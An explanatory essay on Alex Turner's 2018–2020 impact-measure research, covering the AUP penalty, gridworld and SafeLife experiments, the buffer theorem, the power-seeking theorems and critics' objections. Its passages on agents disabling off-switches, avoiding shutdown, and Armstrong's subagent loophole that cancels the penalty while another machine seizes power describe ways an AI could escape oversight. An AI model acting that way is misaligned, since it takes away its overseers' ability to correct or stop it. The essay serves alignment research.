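# Alex Turner's case for impact measure research

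## Impact measures and attainable utility preservation, 2018 to early 2020

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an agent's action or plan changes things, so that designers can penalise large changes. The idea comes from AI safety research, where people worry that a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may do great damage while pursuing it. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, took up the subject in 2018. In July 2019 he began *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name TurnTrout. He closed the sequence in February 2020 by arguing that research on impact measures is worth doing, though he was not very excited about using them to restrain advanced AI. By then he had proposed a method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), and run some experiments with it, and a number of people had criticised his work.

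### What a reward function leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward. At each step it is in some state, meaning the current situation (such as where the robot and boxes are), and it takes an action. A reward function gives a number for that action in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Later reward usually counts slightly less than earlier reward. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much less. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent would collect if it took that action now and acted optimally from then on.

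Designers leave most of what they care about out of the reward function. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic factory assistant that is rewarded for making widgets, but whose designers forget to mention the paint, the expensive machinery or the workers. They can correct the reward function once they see the robot misbehave, but that won't undo any damage it has already done to the machinery. Nor can they list every possible harm in advance, because any action has a great many effects. An impact measure is meant to avoid the need for such a list by penalising large changes of any kind, which should keep the agent away from most of the harms nobody thought of. Researchers must still decide what to measure change in.

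### From changed objects to changed abilities

Early in 2018, Turner first proposed defining impact by changes to objects. A vase that becomes a heap of shards has changed its identity, and designers could give the agent a whitelist of permitted changes. He soon found a dilemma in any penalty on "effects on the world". Penalizing the agent for every effect gives it a reason to stop other people from causing effects too, but exempting effects that others cause gives it a reason to get others to cause them on its behalf.

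In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner redefined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, having concluded that it was a mistake to think in terms of effects on the world. This ability is called attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation if it acted as well as possible. Making one paperclip has low impact by this definition, because the agent can still do almost everything it could do before. Turning the planet into paperclips has enormous impact, because it uses up energy and matter that every other goal needs. Turner also counted gains as impact, such as when an agent invents a powerful, general optimisation algorithm and becomes better able to achieve nearly any goal.

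Turner would ideally have measured what people can attain, but that is complicated, and he thought that measuring the agent's own abilities led to better behaviour anyway, so he used those as a proxy. The 2018 formula summed changes in the agent's ability to achieve every computable goal, giving simpler goals more weight. It limited the agent's total impact to some multiple of the impact of a trivial act, such as making a single paperclip. Turner acknowledged that no real system could consider every computable goal, and the version that he and his co-authors tested a year later is much simpler.

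### The AUP equation

The designers supply the task reward R and also one or more auxiliary rewards: reward functions, often random, whose only use is to register how an action changes the agent's abilities. With a single auxiliary reward, whose Q-values are written Q below, the agent maximises

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| ÷ Q(s, ∅)

Here s is the state, a is the action and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for the gap between what it could achieve on the auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing. Dividing by the Q-value of doing nothing turns the gap into a proportion, so the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary reward doesn't affect the penalty. With several auxiliary rewards, the formula divides the sum of the gaps by the sum of the Q-values of doing nothing. λ is the penalty strength, and a higher λ makes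 the agent more cautious.

In an invented example, a robot can reach its goal by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, for a reward of 1, or by walking round the box, which takes longer and gives a reward of 0.95. Its auxiliary Q-value is 10 if it waits, 4 if it pushes the box and 9.8 if it walks round. The proportional losses are 0.6 and 0.02, so with a penalty weight of λ, pushing is worth 1 − 0.6λ and walking round is worth 0.95 − 0.02λ. Walking round is better once 0.58λ exceeds 0.05, or when λ is above about 0.086. Once λ passes 47.5, both routes are worth less than zero and the robot does nothing, since waiting has no penalty. The usable range of λ is wide in this example because the two routes have very different effects on the auxiliary value but similar rewards.

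Two details of the formula were disputed. The first is that it compares each action with doing nothing at that step, whereas earlier methods compared the present with the starting state or with a world in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues defend their choice with the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken. A penalty measured against that world keeps adding up while the vase is intact, so the robot does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

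The penalty also uses an absolute value, so it applies when the agent becomes more able as well as less. If the agent expects its operators to switch it off, avoiding shutdown raises its auxiliary Q-values compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding. A commenter on the 2018 post worried that a penalty on gains could cripple the agent, because the formula doesn't distinguish a supervisor's off-switch from an ordinary obstacle that the agent should remove.

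### The gridworld tests

*Conservative Agency* reports tests in five gridworlds, tiny board-like levels in which the agent moves one square at a time or waits. In four of them reaching a goal square pays 1, and each level contains one tempting side effect:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner from which nothing can retrieve it.
- Damage: bumping into a pacing human.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. The best outcome here is to accept shutdown and miss the goal.
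- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, for which the agent earns its reward, and then putting it back.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a human.

The experimenters recorded a penalty of 2 for the side effect, but the agent never saw this penalty. By default they drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random and set λ to 0.67. They compared AUP with an ordinary reward-maximiser, variants of AUP that each changed one design choice, and relative reachability, a 2018 method from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

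| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a planning model | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
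| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary reward-maximiser | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The second row shows a weakness in the agent without a model, which compares acting with waiting for only one step. After that step, it could still disable the switch. In a worked example with one auxiliary reward for staying switched on, Turner and colleagues show that disabling the switch therefore incurs a penalty of only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used. The agent in the first row avoids this error by using a perfect model of its small environment to simulate several steps ahead.

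These results support Turner's idea in particular less than the table's clean first row suggests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value, so the table is mostly evidence for those two choices and offers little evidence for the move from states to goals. The auxiliary rewards are more telling. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, an experimenter would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that discouraged the side effect, but five were enough. That fits Turner's claim that abilities rise and fall together, at least in worlds with a few dozen states.

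### The SafeLife tests

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, applied AUP in a harder setting, the game SafeLife. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020, after Turner had closed the sequence. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. The game has billions of states and generates its levels at random. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas (the "append" tasks) or for removing red cells (the "prune" task). It earns nothing for green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them.

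Random rewards over so many states would have been impossible to learn from, so the experimenters let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no side-effect penalty. The second was DQN, another standard algorithm, and the third, "Naive", penalised every cell that differed from its starting value.

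AUP did best on the easiest task and on the most chaotic one. On append-still-easy, it caused 27.8% as many side effects as PPO after five million steps and overtook PPO on reward. On append-spawn, where new yellow cells keep appearing at random, it earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of the side effects, while the Naive agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

AUP did worse on the other two tasks. On prune-still-easy, it removed only a quarter of PPO's side effects, and Naive did much better. On append-still, which has more green cells to damage, AUP still caused 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward than PPO or DQN. Naive again had the lower side-effect score, though it earned less reward than AUP. Those levels are static, so Naive's penalty on any changed cell is close to what the experimenters were scoring.

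Performance was also sensitive to the settings. On append-still-easy, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary rewards instead of one cut reward to 0.2. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because extra auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without hurting task performance. They had tuned their settings on append-still-easy alone and scored agents on their training levels. The experiments show that a penalty that uses no information about what people value can reduce damage in a fairly complicated game, sometimes without lowering reward. But none of these agents could take power from people, which was what Turner feared most.

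### Doubts about a value-neutral measure

In 2019 Turner asked on LessWrong for the best reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures. In several answers, respondents criticized the hope that one could measure impact without first knowing what people value.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued that every useful plan has a huge physical impact. Any computer that does something important gives off heat, shifts the weather, changes when people do things and whom they meet, and eventually changes which children are born. To pick out the changes that matter, an impact measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use, and supplying that might take as much human input as teaching the agent human values directly. In that case, he thought, one could skip the impact measure. He called this more of an impression than a belief.

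Krakovna's list began with the same problem. She argued that a random goal would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Blurring the agent's perception until it cannot see molecules would help, but it might also keep the agent from noticing poisonous gas in a room. She also worried about butterfly effects. People hold each other responsible only for consequences they could easily have predicted. If designers exempt an agent from responsibility for effects that people couldn't easily predict, a very capable agent could deliberately have a large impact through those effects. If designers don't exempt it, no action counts as low-impact. Still, she did not conclude that the project was doomed. She thought a measure could depend on human values as long as it was easier to build than a full account of them. She also thought the most informative next step was to try impact measures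 beyond gridworlds, which is roughly what the SafeLife experiments later did.

Turner replied that both critics were still picturing a comparison between world states, whereas AUP compares what the agent could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after waiting. Warm air and a different set of future children leave the agent about as able as before, so they should hardly count as impact. He illustrated the difference with a choice between rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach and ruining the Earth while leaving people just enough to survive. The rotation has the largest possible impact if impact is measured by which states remain reachable, but it doesn't change what anyone can do. He said that only a handful of readers had understood the point, and he blamed his explanations.

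The reply works better for some auxiliary rewards than for others. Turner asked about using a single auxiliary reward that is 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that her point about air molecules did not apply to that reward, but maintained it for random rewards, which can easily differ between a blue vase and a green vase even when nobody cares about the colour. Filan argued that choosing auxiliary rewards makes the method depend on a description of the world again, and that a poor choice would either forbid everything or miss real harms. Turner asked whether Filan had a central example of this in mind, and Filan said no.

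Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, had an objection that the reply does not address. He thought it hard for any impact measure to be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (able to block every catastrophic plan) and useful (able to let the agent get something done). Researchers had concentrated on the first two. An early form of the point appears in the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which note that a penalty so large that the agent never acts would satisfy nearly all of Turner's proposed criteria for a good measure. Shah guessed that AUP at a cautious setting would rule out most interesting plans, both catastrophic and useful, and that loosening it enough to permit the useful plans would also permit catastrophes. Comparing abilities instead of world states does not show that any setting would permit useful plans and still block catastrophic ones.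 The SafeLife results on λ don't settle the question either, because the worst outcome there was a spoiled green pattern.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In early 2020 Turner gave a reason to think that catastrophic plans differ from useful ones in a way a penalty could detect. He proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because those policies seek power. Power here has its ordinary meaning, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A catastrophe is an event, such as an asteroid strike, that destroys many different agents' ability to get what they want.

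Two claims support the conjecture. The first is that people's long-run prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future, because with energy, time and competence they can rebuild most of what they value. The second is that an agent would realistically take that control away only to better achieve its own goal. Even without any hostility toward people, a paperclip-maker could make more paperclips if it had their resources and they couldn't switch it off. The word "tend" in the conjecture allows for exceptions. A goal best achieved by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an agent that valued human suffering for its own sake would be dangerous even without seeking power.

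If the conjecture holds, catastrophic optimal policies come from the incentive to gain power, so an agent without that incentive should not have a catastrophic optimal policy. Conceptual AUP is the informal instruction to achieve the goal without gaining power. An agent told to make paperclips this way would not build a chain of factories or copy itself, but it would still act, since it earns reward for paperclips. Turner expected it to do something like modestly improve the production process. The agent needs no theory of human values and no way to separate its butterfly effects from other people's, because it only has to track its own power. The same restriction stops a well-meaning agent from taking power for good ends, so nobody could ask such an agent to secure the world's future by itself.

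Turner considered this a conceptual solution to impact measurement, but said explicitly that the equations did not yet capture it. The AUP formula measures an agent's ability to pursue whatever auxiliary goals its designers supply, which is at best a proxy for power. Later in the sequence he proposed a variant, own-reward AUP, that penalises the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own task goal.

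## February 2020: the argument for a safety margin

Shah doubted that any penalty strength would let an agent do something useful and still stop it from causing a catastrophe. On 25 February 2020, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, discussed how to choose the strength in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* He assumed that designers already had a good impact measure and asked how much impact they should allow. He proposed starting with an allowance so small that the agent does nothing, raising it slowly until the agent does something useful, and stopping there. He also proved that, under a certain condition, the agent reaches a useful plan before a catastrophic one.

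### Raising the allowance

Suppose the agent scores each plan as its utility minus a penalty, which is the plan's impact divided by B. Utility is how well the plan achieves the goal the designers wrote down, and B is the impact allowance. B is the inverse of the penalty strength λ, so a larger B shrinks the penalty and lets the agent choose plans with more impact.

In an invented example, doing nothing has a utility and an impact of 0, a safe plan has utility 0.5 and impact 1, and a catastrophe has utility 1 and impact 10. The catastrophe has the highest utility because the written goal is slightly wrong.

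| B | Doing nothing | Safe plan | Catastrophe | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −9 | nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | safe plan (tie) |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | safe plan |
| 18 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | catastrophe (tie) |
| 25 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.6 | catastrophe |

The agent chooses the safe plan when B reaches 2 and switches to the catastrophe only when B reaches 18. Without the safe plan, it would have switched at B = 10. The safe plan delays the switch because the catastrophe offers only 0.5 more utility than the safe plan, for 9 more impact. In general, the agent moves to a plan with higher utility once B exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

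Turner illustrates the rule with a choice between mowing a lawn, which pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round, which pays $45 for four. The round pays $11.25 an hour on average, but someone who values their time at $10 an hour should still mow the lawn, because the three extra hours bring in only $25.

The procedure fails if the measure scores the catastrophe too low. Suppose the agent finds a loophole that makes the catastrophe measure 1.2 instead of 10. The agent then chooses the catastrophe once B reaches 1.2, when the safe plan still scores below zero, and it doesn't choose the safe plan at any allowance. Raising B slowly doesn't help, because the catastrophe is the first thing the agent does.

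### The buffer theorem

Turner calls a set of plans α-buffered if the allowance at which the agent could first choose a catastrophe is at least 1 + α times the allowance by which it chooses a satisfactory plan. In the example the ratio is 18 ÷ 2 = 9, so the buffer is 8. Real designers won't have a list of every plan, so his Theorem 11 uses four numbers that they might be able to estimate. With utility running from 0 to 1, the simple form of the condition is

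(smallest catastrophic impact ÷ largest reasonable impact) × (best reasonable utility − worst reasonable utility) ≥ 1 + α

In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. That gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, which is a 2-buffer.

Suppose the reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1. The best of them has at least 0.3 more utility than any plan too poor to count as reasonable, so the agent will prefer it by the time B reaches 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe has an impact of at least 10 and gains at most 1 in utility over doing nothing, so the agent can't choose it until B reaches 10, which is three times as high.

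A refined version compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has utility 0.4, a catastrophe gains at most 0.6 in utility over that plan and adds at least 9 in impact, so the agent can't choose the catastrophe until B reaches 15. Dividing 15 by 3.3 gives 4.5. Turner reports this as "4.5-buffering", but by his definition 4.5 is the ratio 1 + α and the buffer α is 3.5. An exercise in his post applies the definition correctly, so this looks like a slip. It doesn't harm the argument, since he thought even a 2-buffer was probably more than designers would need.

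Donald Hobson, a commenter, preferred a hard limit on impact. He worried that a plan with enormous impact could have enough utility to outweigh any penalty. Turner replied that this can't happen if utility is capped at 1. He agreed that a hard limit gives a simpler guarantee, because the limit would have to be ten times as high to allow a catastrophe with ten times the impact. He still preferred the penalty, partly because it reflects diminishing returns.

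The theorem assumes a finite set of plans and an agent that picks the plan with the highest score. It doesn't give a safe starting value for B. Turner poses a puzzle about a team that has proved a 1-buffer and intends to start at B = 1. The proof doesn't show that 1 is safe, because the buffer is only a ratio, and the catastrophe might already be the best plan at B = 0.001. He suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip and increasing B by the same amount each time.

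Each increase in B must also be small enough not to jump over the gap. With a 1-buffer and a safe start, any increase that less than doubles B is small enough. The designers must then recognise a satisfactory plan and stop increasing B, since an agent with a large enough allowance behaves like an ordinary maximiser.

Most of the difficulty is in establishing the tenfold ratio. Turner accepted that designers would have to argue for it informally, but he thought they would at least be arguing about the right quantity. His theorem makes Shah's doubt more precise, since someone has to find a formula that gives every catastrophe several times the impact of a useful plan.

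### From auxiliary rewards to the agent's own reward

In the next post of the sequence, Turner looked for such a formula for a superhuman agent, one that can work out optimal policies instantly. He began with the existing AUP equation and a single auxiliary reward for being switched on. Survival seemed a good proxy for power, since gathering resources and avoiding shutdown both help an agent stay on.

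But a clever enough agent could game it by building a machine that steps in whenever the agent pursues survival for its own sake, and limits it to the prospects it had before. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same while it gained as much power as it liked for its real task. This is the same kind of loophole as the catastrophe that measures 1.2.

Turner therefore replaced the auxiliary reward with the agent's own task reward. If agents seek power for the sake of their own goals, a penalty on becoming more able to achieve the task goal should remove the incentive. The agent can't keep the measured ability flat while raising the one it cares about, because they are the same ability. He then made three more changes:

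- **Immediate reward.** The Q-value of an action includes the reward it earns at once, so the agent was paying a penalty for ordinary success. Turner compared only what it could achieve from the next state onwards. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing reward in a single step is safe.
- **The divisor.** The old formula divided by the Q-value of doing nothing, which grows with the agent's power and so shrinks the penalty. Turner thought that going from 90% to 99% of the best possible result would take far more power than going from 50% to 90%, and would probably mean taking it from people. He divided instead by what the agent loses by waiting for one step.
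- **Losses.** He penalised only gains in ability, so that the agent could use up a one-off reward or follow a modest policy without paying for it.

Write V(s) for the total discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if it acted optimally for its task. The result, which Turner numbered equation 5, is

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(V(next state after a) − V(next state after ∅), 0) ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

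Where the next state is uncertain, the formula uses expected values. If waiting costs nothing, the divisor is zero and the agent waits. Turner then combined the equation with his theorem. If equation 5 penalises catastrophic plans at least, say, ten times as much as the most impactful reasonable plan, designers can be sure of avoiding catastrophe by starting with a large λ and lowering it slowly.

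Turner checked equation 5 in one gridworld, Correction, where the agent has to disable its off-switch to reach the goal. The model-free AUP agent from the earlier tests disables the switch whenever λ is 1 or less. The own-reward agent does so only when λ is at most 0.125, so it accepts shutdown over a wider range of settings. This is weak evidence, because an agent that never does anything also passes this level. He also noted that the penalty came from following the optimal route before reaching the goal, so an agent crossing an empty room would incur it too.

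### Doing nothing or optimising fully

Krakovna expected an own-reward agent either to do nothing or to optimise its reward fully, depending on λ, because the penalty directly opposes the task reward. Shah had reached a similar conclusion through algebra.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 after n steps and nothing before then, each step along the best route leaves the agent better placed than waiting would. Equation 5 divides this gain by what the agent would lose by waiting, which is almost exactly the same amount, so the penalty for each step is about λ whether the gain is large or small. Over the whole route the agent is penalized about nλ for a reward of 1, so it follows the route to the end only if λ is below roughly 1/n, which is about 0.05 for a task of twenty steps. Above that threshold, the agent prefers to stay where it is.

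The penalty in this example depends on the number of steps, not on what the agent does in them. A twenty-step errand and a twenty-step takeover receive the same penalty when each is the best way to get the reward. The ratio of their impacts is then 1, but Turner's argument requires a ratio of about 10.

In his own calculation, Shah considered an optimal policy that runs forever and concluded that its total penalty was infinite. His penalty per step is right, but the total is too high because he didn't discount later penalties. He also tried a constant divisor. In a simple world where waiting changes nothing, that version penalises the agent in proportion to how good its state is for its task. He thought both versions were closer to satisficing (settling for a good enough result) or quantilization (choosing at random among the better actions) than to any measure of power, and he would rather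 use one of those methods because they are simpler.

Shah had trouble with the informal version as well. He didn't know what it meant to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner offered the example of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a source of steel that reduces the defect rate. He couldn't tell which of these counted as increasing capacity. Turner said these were good questions and that he still had an intuition that the idea had some merit.

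Another problem is that a perfect planner never gains power by its own reckoning, because it has foreseen everything it will do and so always had the power it later uses. Turner accepted this point and said it made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for "don't gain power". He suggested that people ordinarily think of power as opportunities that an actor of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit.

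Krakovna proposed an experiment that would address the main worry directly. The agent's task is to put a strawberry on a plate. It can do this without taking over the world, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing. Turner would need to show that the agent can take the harmless option, instead of only switching between takeover and inaction as λ changes. Unlike the Correction level, a successful result would show that the gap his theorem requires exists in at least one environment.

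She also objected that own-reward AUP can't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle. Breaking a vase may affect random auxiliary rewards, but it won't affect the task reward if the task has nothing to do with vases. Turner agreed that the method was wrong for SafeLife and similar problems. He had designed it for superhuman agents, and he expected a sufficiently smart agent to avoid breaking vases anyway as long as people had power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble.

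### Catastrophes without power-seeking

Turner's decision to set side effects aside relied on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, and Krakovna wasn't convinced that it held. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world, so a superintelligent AI could trigger them without seeking power. She imagined that an AI is given the task of designing new viruses in a laboratory, and one of these viruses escapes and kills most life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, own-reward AUP doesn't penalise the AI for the pandemic, though it does penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks.

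This is a good counterexample to the equation. How strongly it counts against the conjecture depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that needs people to keep its laboratory running has a reason of its own to contain the virus. An agent that can run the laboratory without them, or that has already collected its last reward, has no such reason. Krakovna's AI is merely indifferent to people, which is a much more ordinary flaw in a goal than either of the exceptions Turner allowed in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*.

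The wording of the conjecture makes the disagreement harder to settle. In *Human values are complicated and fragile*, a commenter pointed out that Turner meant a claim about catastrophes: if the optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, it is catastrophic because it seeks power. The published sentence instead describes what unaligned goals tend to do. Turner's method needs the claim about catastrophes because, even if most unaligned goals lead to power-seeking, a penalty on power does nothing to prevent a catastrophe with another cause.

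### Emptying the penalty

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had spent years designing impact measures and looking for flaws in them, found a weakness in comparing the agent's action with waiting. An agent can restrict its own future actions so that acting and waiting leave it equally well placed, and from then on it incurs no penalty.

In his clearest case, the agent builds a second machine, called a subagent. The subagent pursues the task as hard as it can and holds the original agent back so that nothing the original does makes any difference. From then on, the original's penalty is zero, while the subagent takes whatever power it can use.

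The agent can also avoid a penalty during construction. It programs the subagent to spend its first turn restraining the original agent if construction finishes on time, and to start on the task at once if construction finishes a turn late. As a result, pausing for a turn has the same expected value as continuing to build. Armstrong stressed that the subagent isn't essential, since an agent could limit itself in many other ways, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

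Turner had expected own-reward AUP to rule this out, because an agent that cancelled its penalty would also destroy its ability to do the task better. But the agent doesn't need that ability if the subagent does the task for it. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's general point and came to think it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution.

Turner still drew some encouragement from the history of AUP, in which critics had repeatedly claimed to find a fatal problem that turned out to be a fixable design choice. Armstrong replied, half in jest, that people had also repeatedly claimed to have an impact measure that would work, and he had always found a way to break it. But he counted it mildly in AUP's favour that this version had been harder to break than usual.

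Another commenter worried that an agent could exploit the new divisor by arranging a moment when one available action is extremely valuable. Waiting would then seem to lose a great deal, and other gains in power would look small by comparison. The agent might, for instance, give up distant galaxies to get total control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that the outcome would depend on whether a buffer existed between reasonable and catastrophic plans. He admitted that the divisor, unlike his other changes, did not follow from the conjecture, and that he had found it by looking for a scaling that made sense in many situations and was hard to game.

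Turner said in these discussions that equation 5 was not safe to put in an advanced agent. He later agreed that it penalises the agent for moving towards its objective, which he called weird, and said that penalising average gains across many goals would create more sensible incentives. He still believed in conceptual AUP. He thought critics were asking whether the problem was solved. He agreed that it wasn't, but he had written the sequence to show that the research was making progress.

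## February 2020: the argument that the research clears up confusion

A few days after publishing the buffer theorem, Turner wrote a short post on why impact measure research was still worth doing. He began by conceding that he saw a decent chance that nobody would find a simple, airtight equation for conceptual AUP, mostly because specifying any reward function perfectly is so hard. He also said he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He wanted to continue mainly because the work had made people less confused about power and agency.

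Turner did have some hope for the equation, because the idea behind it is simple and earlier problems with AUP had proved fixable. He also said that power helps with almost any goal, so there are many ways to measure it, which makes it more likely that one of them works. Having many measures helps less than this suggests, because they are not independent. Turner's versions all compare acting with waiting, and Armstrong's subagent exploits that comparison.

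### Why Turner was not excited about restraining advanced AI

Safety measures take time and money, so competing developers have a reason to skip them. An impact measure requires computing power and programming effort. Turner's procedure of slowly raising the allowance also adds training time.

Impact measures would be most useful in a world where people can build powerful AI but can't align it. Every developer would have to keep its agents on a cautious setting until somebody found a way to a stable future. The first developer to set the penalty too low, or to drop it, would cause a disaster for everyone. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts, Turner compared the setting to a knob and said he expected someone to turn it too far. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%. The buffer theorem doesn't solve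 this problem, because it protects only the designers who follow the procedure.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had raised a different problem. He doubted that a single agent would suddenly seize control, and thought it more likely that AI would make the world change faster and faster, until people had to rely on AI to achieve anything and could no longer choose their direction. They would want AI to help them design agreements, negotiate and improve their institutions. Christiano couldn't see what "low impact" would mean for such work, or how the bad outcomes involved more impact than the intended ones. In his view, impact measures suited a world where people had the technology for radical change, had agreed not to use it, and mainly feared accidents. He found that situation coherent but unlikely.

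Turner had replied that limiting each agent would also limit how far it could push the world, which might slow things down. He said a good measure would ensure that many agents together had no more impact than the sum of their separate allowances. But even if someone found such a measure, a million small allowances could add up to a large change, which is close to what Christiano was worried about. By February 2020, Turner counted the gradual scenario among his own reasons for doubt.

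Another problem, he told AXRP, is that an impact measure doesn't address inner alignment, the question of whether training produces an agent that pursues the goal its designers wrote down. A penalty in that goal may do nothing if the trained agent pursues something else.

### Deconfusion as a reason for research

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote about impact measures on LessWrong, had described four ways in which they could help:

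- As a regulariser, a penalty would keep an AI cautious while it was still learning what people value. It might begin with laundry and dishes, and take on something like running a company only after gathering much more evidence.
- As a safety protocol, a penalty would restrain an AI during training and testing, when nobody yet knew what it was trying to do. Designers could remove it before deployment.
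- As an influence-limiter, a permanent penalty would confine an AI to answering questions or performing one limited task. Barnett doubted that such a system could compete with AIs that had no penalty.
- As deconfusion, the research would improve how people think about AI, even if nobody ever used an impact measure.

Turner was most excited about the fourth. The objections about competition and careless developers apply mainly to the other three, because a clearer concept is useful whatever kind of AI people build.

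The word "deconfusion" comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. In MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions*, Soares describes it as enabling people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he had learned concepts from later mathematicians that cleared up the confusion. He thought people had also become less confused about AI risk since 1998, when they would still say that anyone could just unplug a dangerous machine.

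Soares believed that researchers could not yet say precisely what the alignment problem was, so they first needed clearer concepts. He admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what people could do with the new understanding. Turner had stronger evidence of progress, because he and his co-authors had proved theorems about a question people were already arguing over.

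### What the theory of power-seeking says

AI researchers disagreed about whether power-seeking is convergently instrumental, meaning that it helps with a wide range of goals. Some expected highly intelligent agents to seek power for this reason, and others thought this prediction attributed human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced this dispute with the question of what optimal policies do for most reward functions in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

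They first needed a measure of power. POWER is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is again the most reward the agent could collect from state s, this time under a reward function R. The average is taken over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer control. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

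In an invented example, an agent can go left to state X, where it stays forever, or right to a junction. From the junction it can go to Y or Z, where it also stays forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. X has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward, because the agent has no choices left there. The junction has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of Y's and Z's rewards. Going right therefore seeks power compared with going left.

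If γ is close to 1, the agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. X, Y and Z are equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them are on the right, so going right is optimal two-thirds of the time. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about its next state, so it compares X with the junction, and each direction is optimal half the time.

When Turner wrote his February 2020 post, the theory assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed, as they are here. He acknowledged that real goals aren't like that. By July 2021 he and his co-authors had replaced the assumption with a counting argument. Any three different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, can be assigned to X, Y and Z in six ways. X receives the largest reward in two of them, so a far-sighted agent should go right in the other four.

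The general theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, with the same structure but relabelled states, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many reorderings of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also has an extra outcome that is best for some reward function, the reverse does not hold for every initial assignment.

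Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a single final state and the agent could instead stay forever in any of at least two others. A similar result holds for every discount factor, but it also requires the intermediate steps to match, and that condition is hard to satisfy. All these results assume an optimal agent in a finite environment that it can fully observe.

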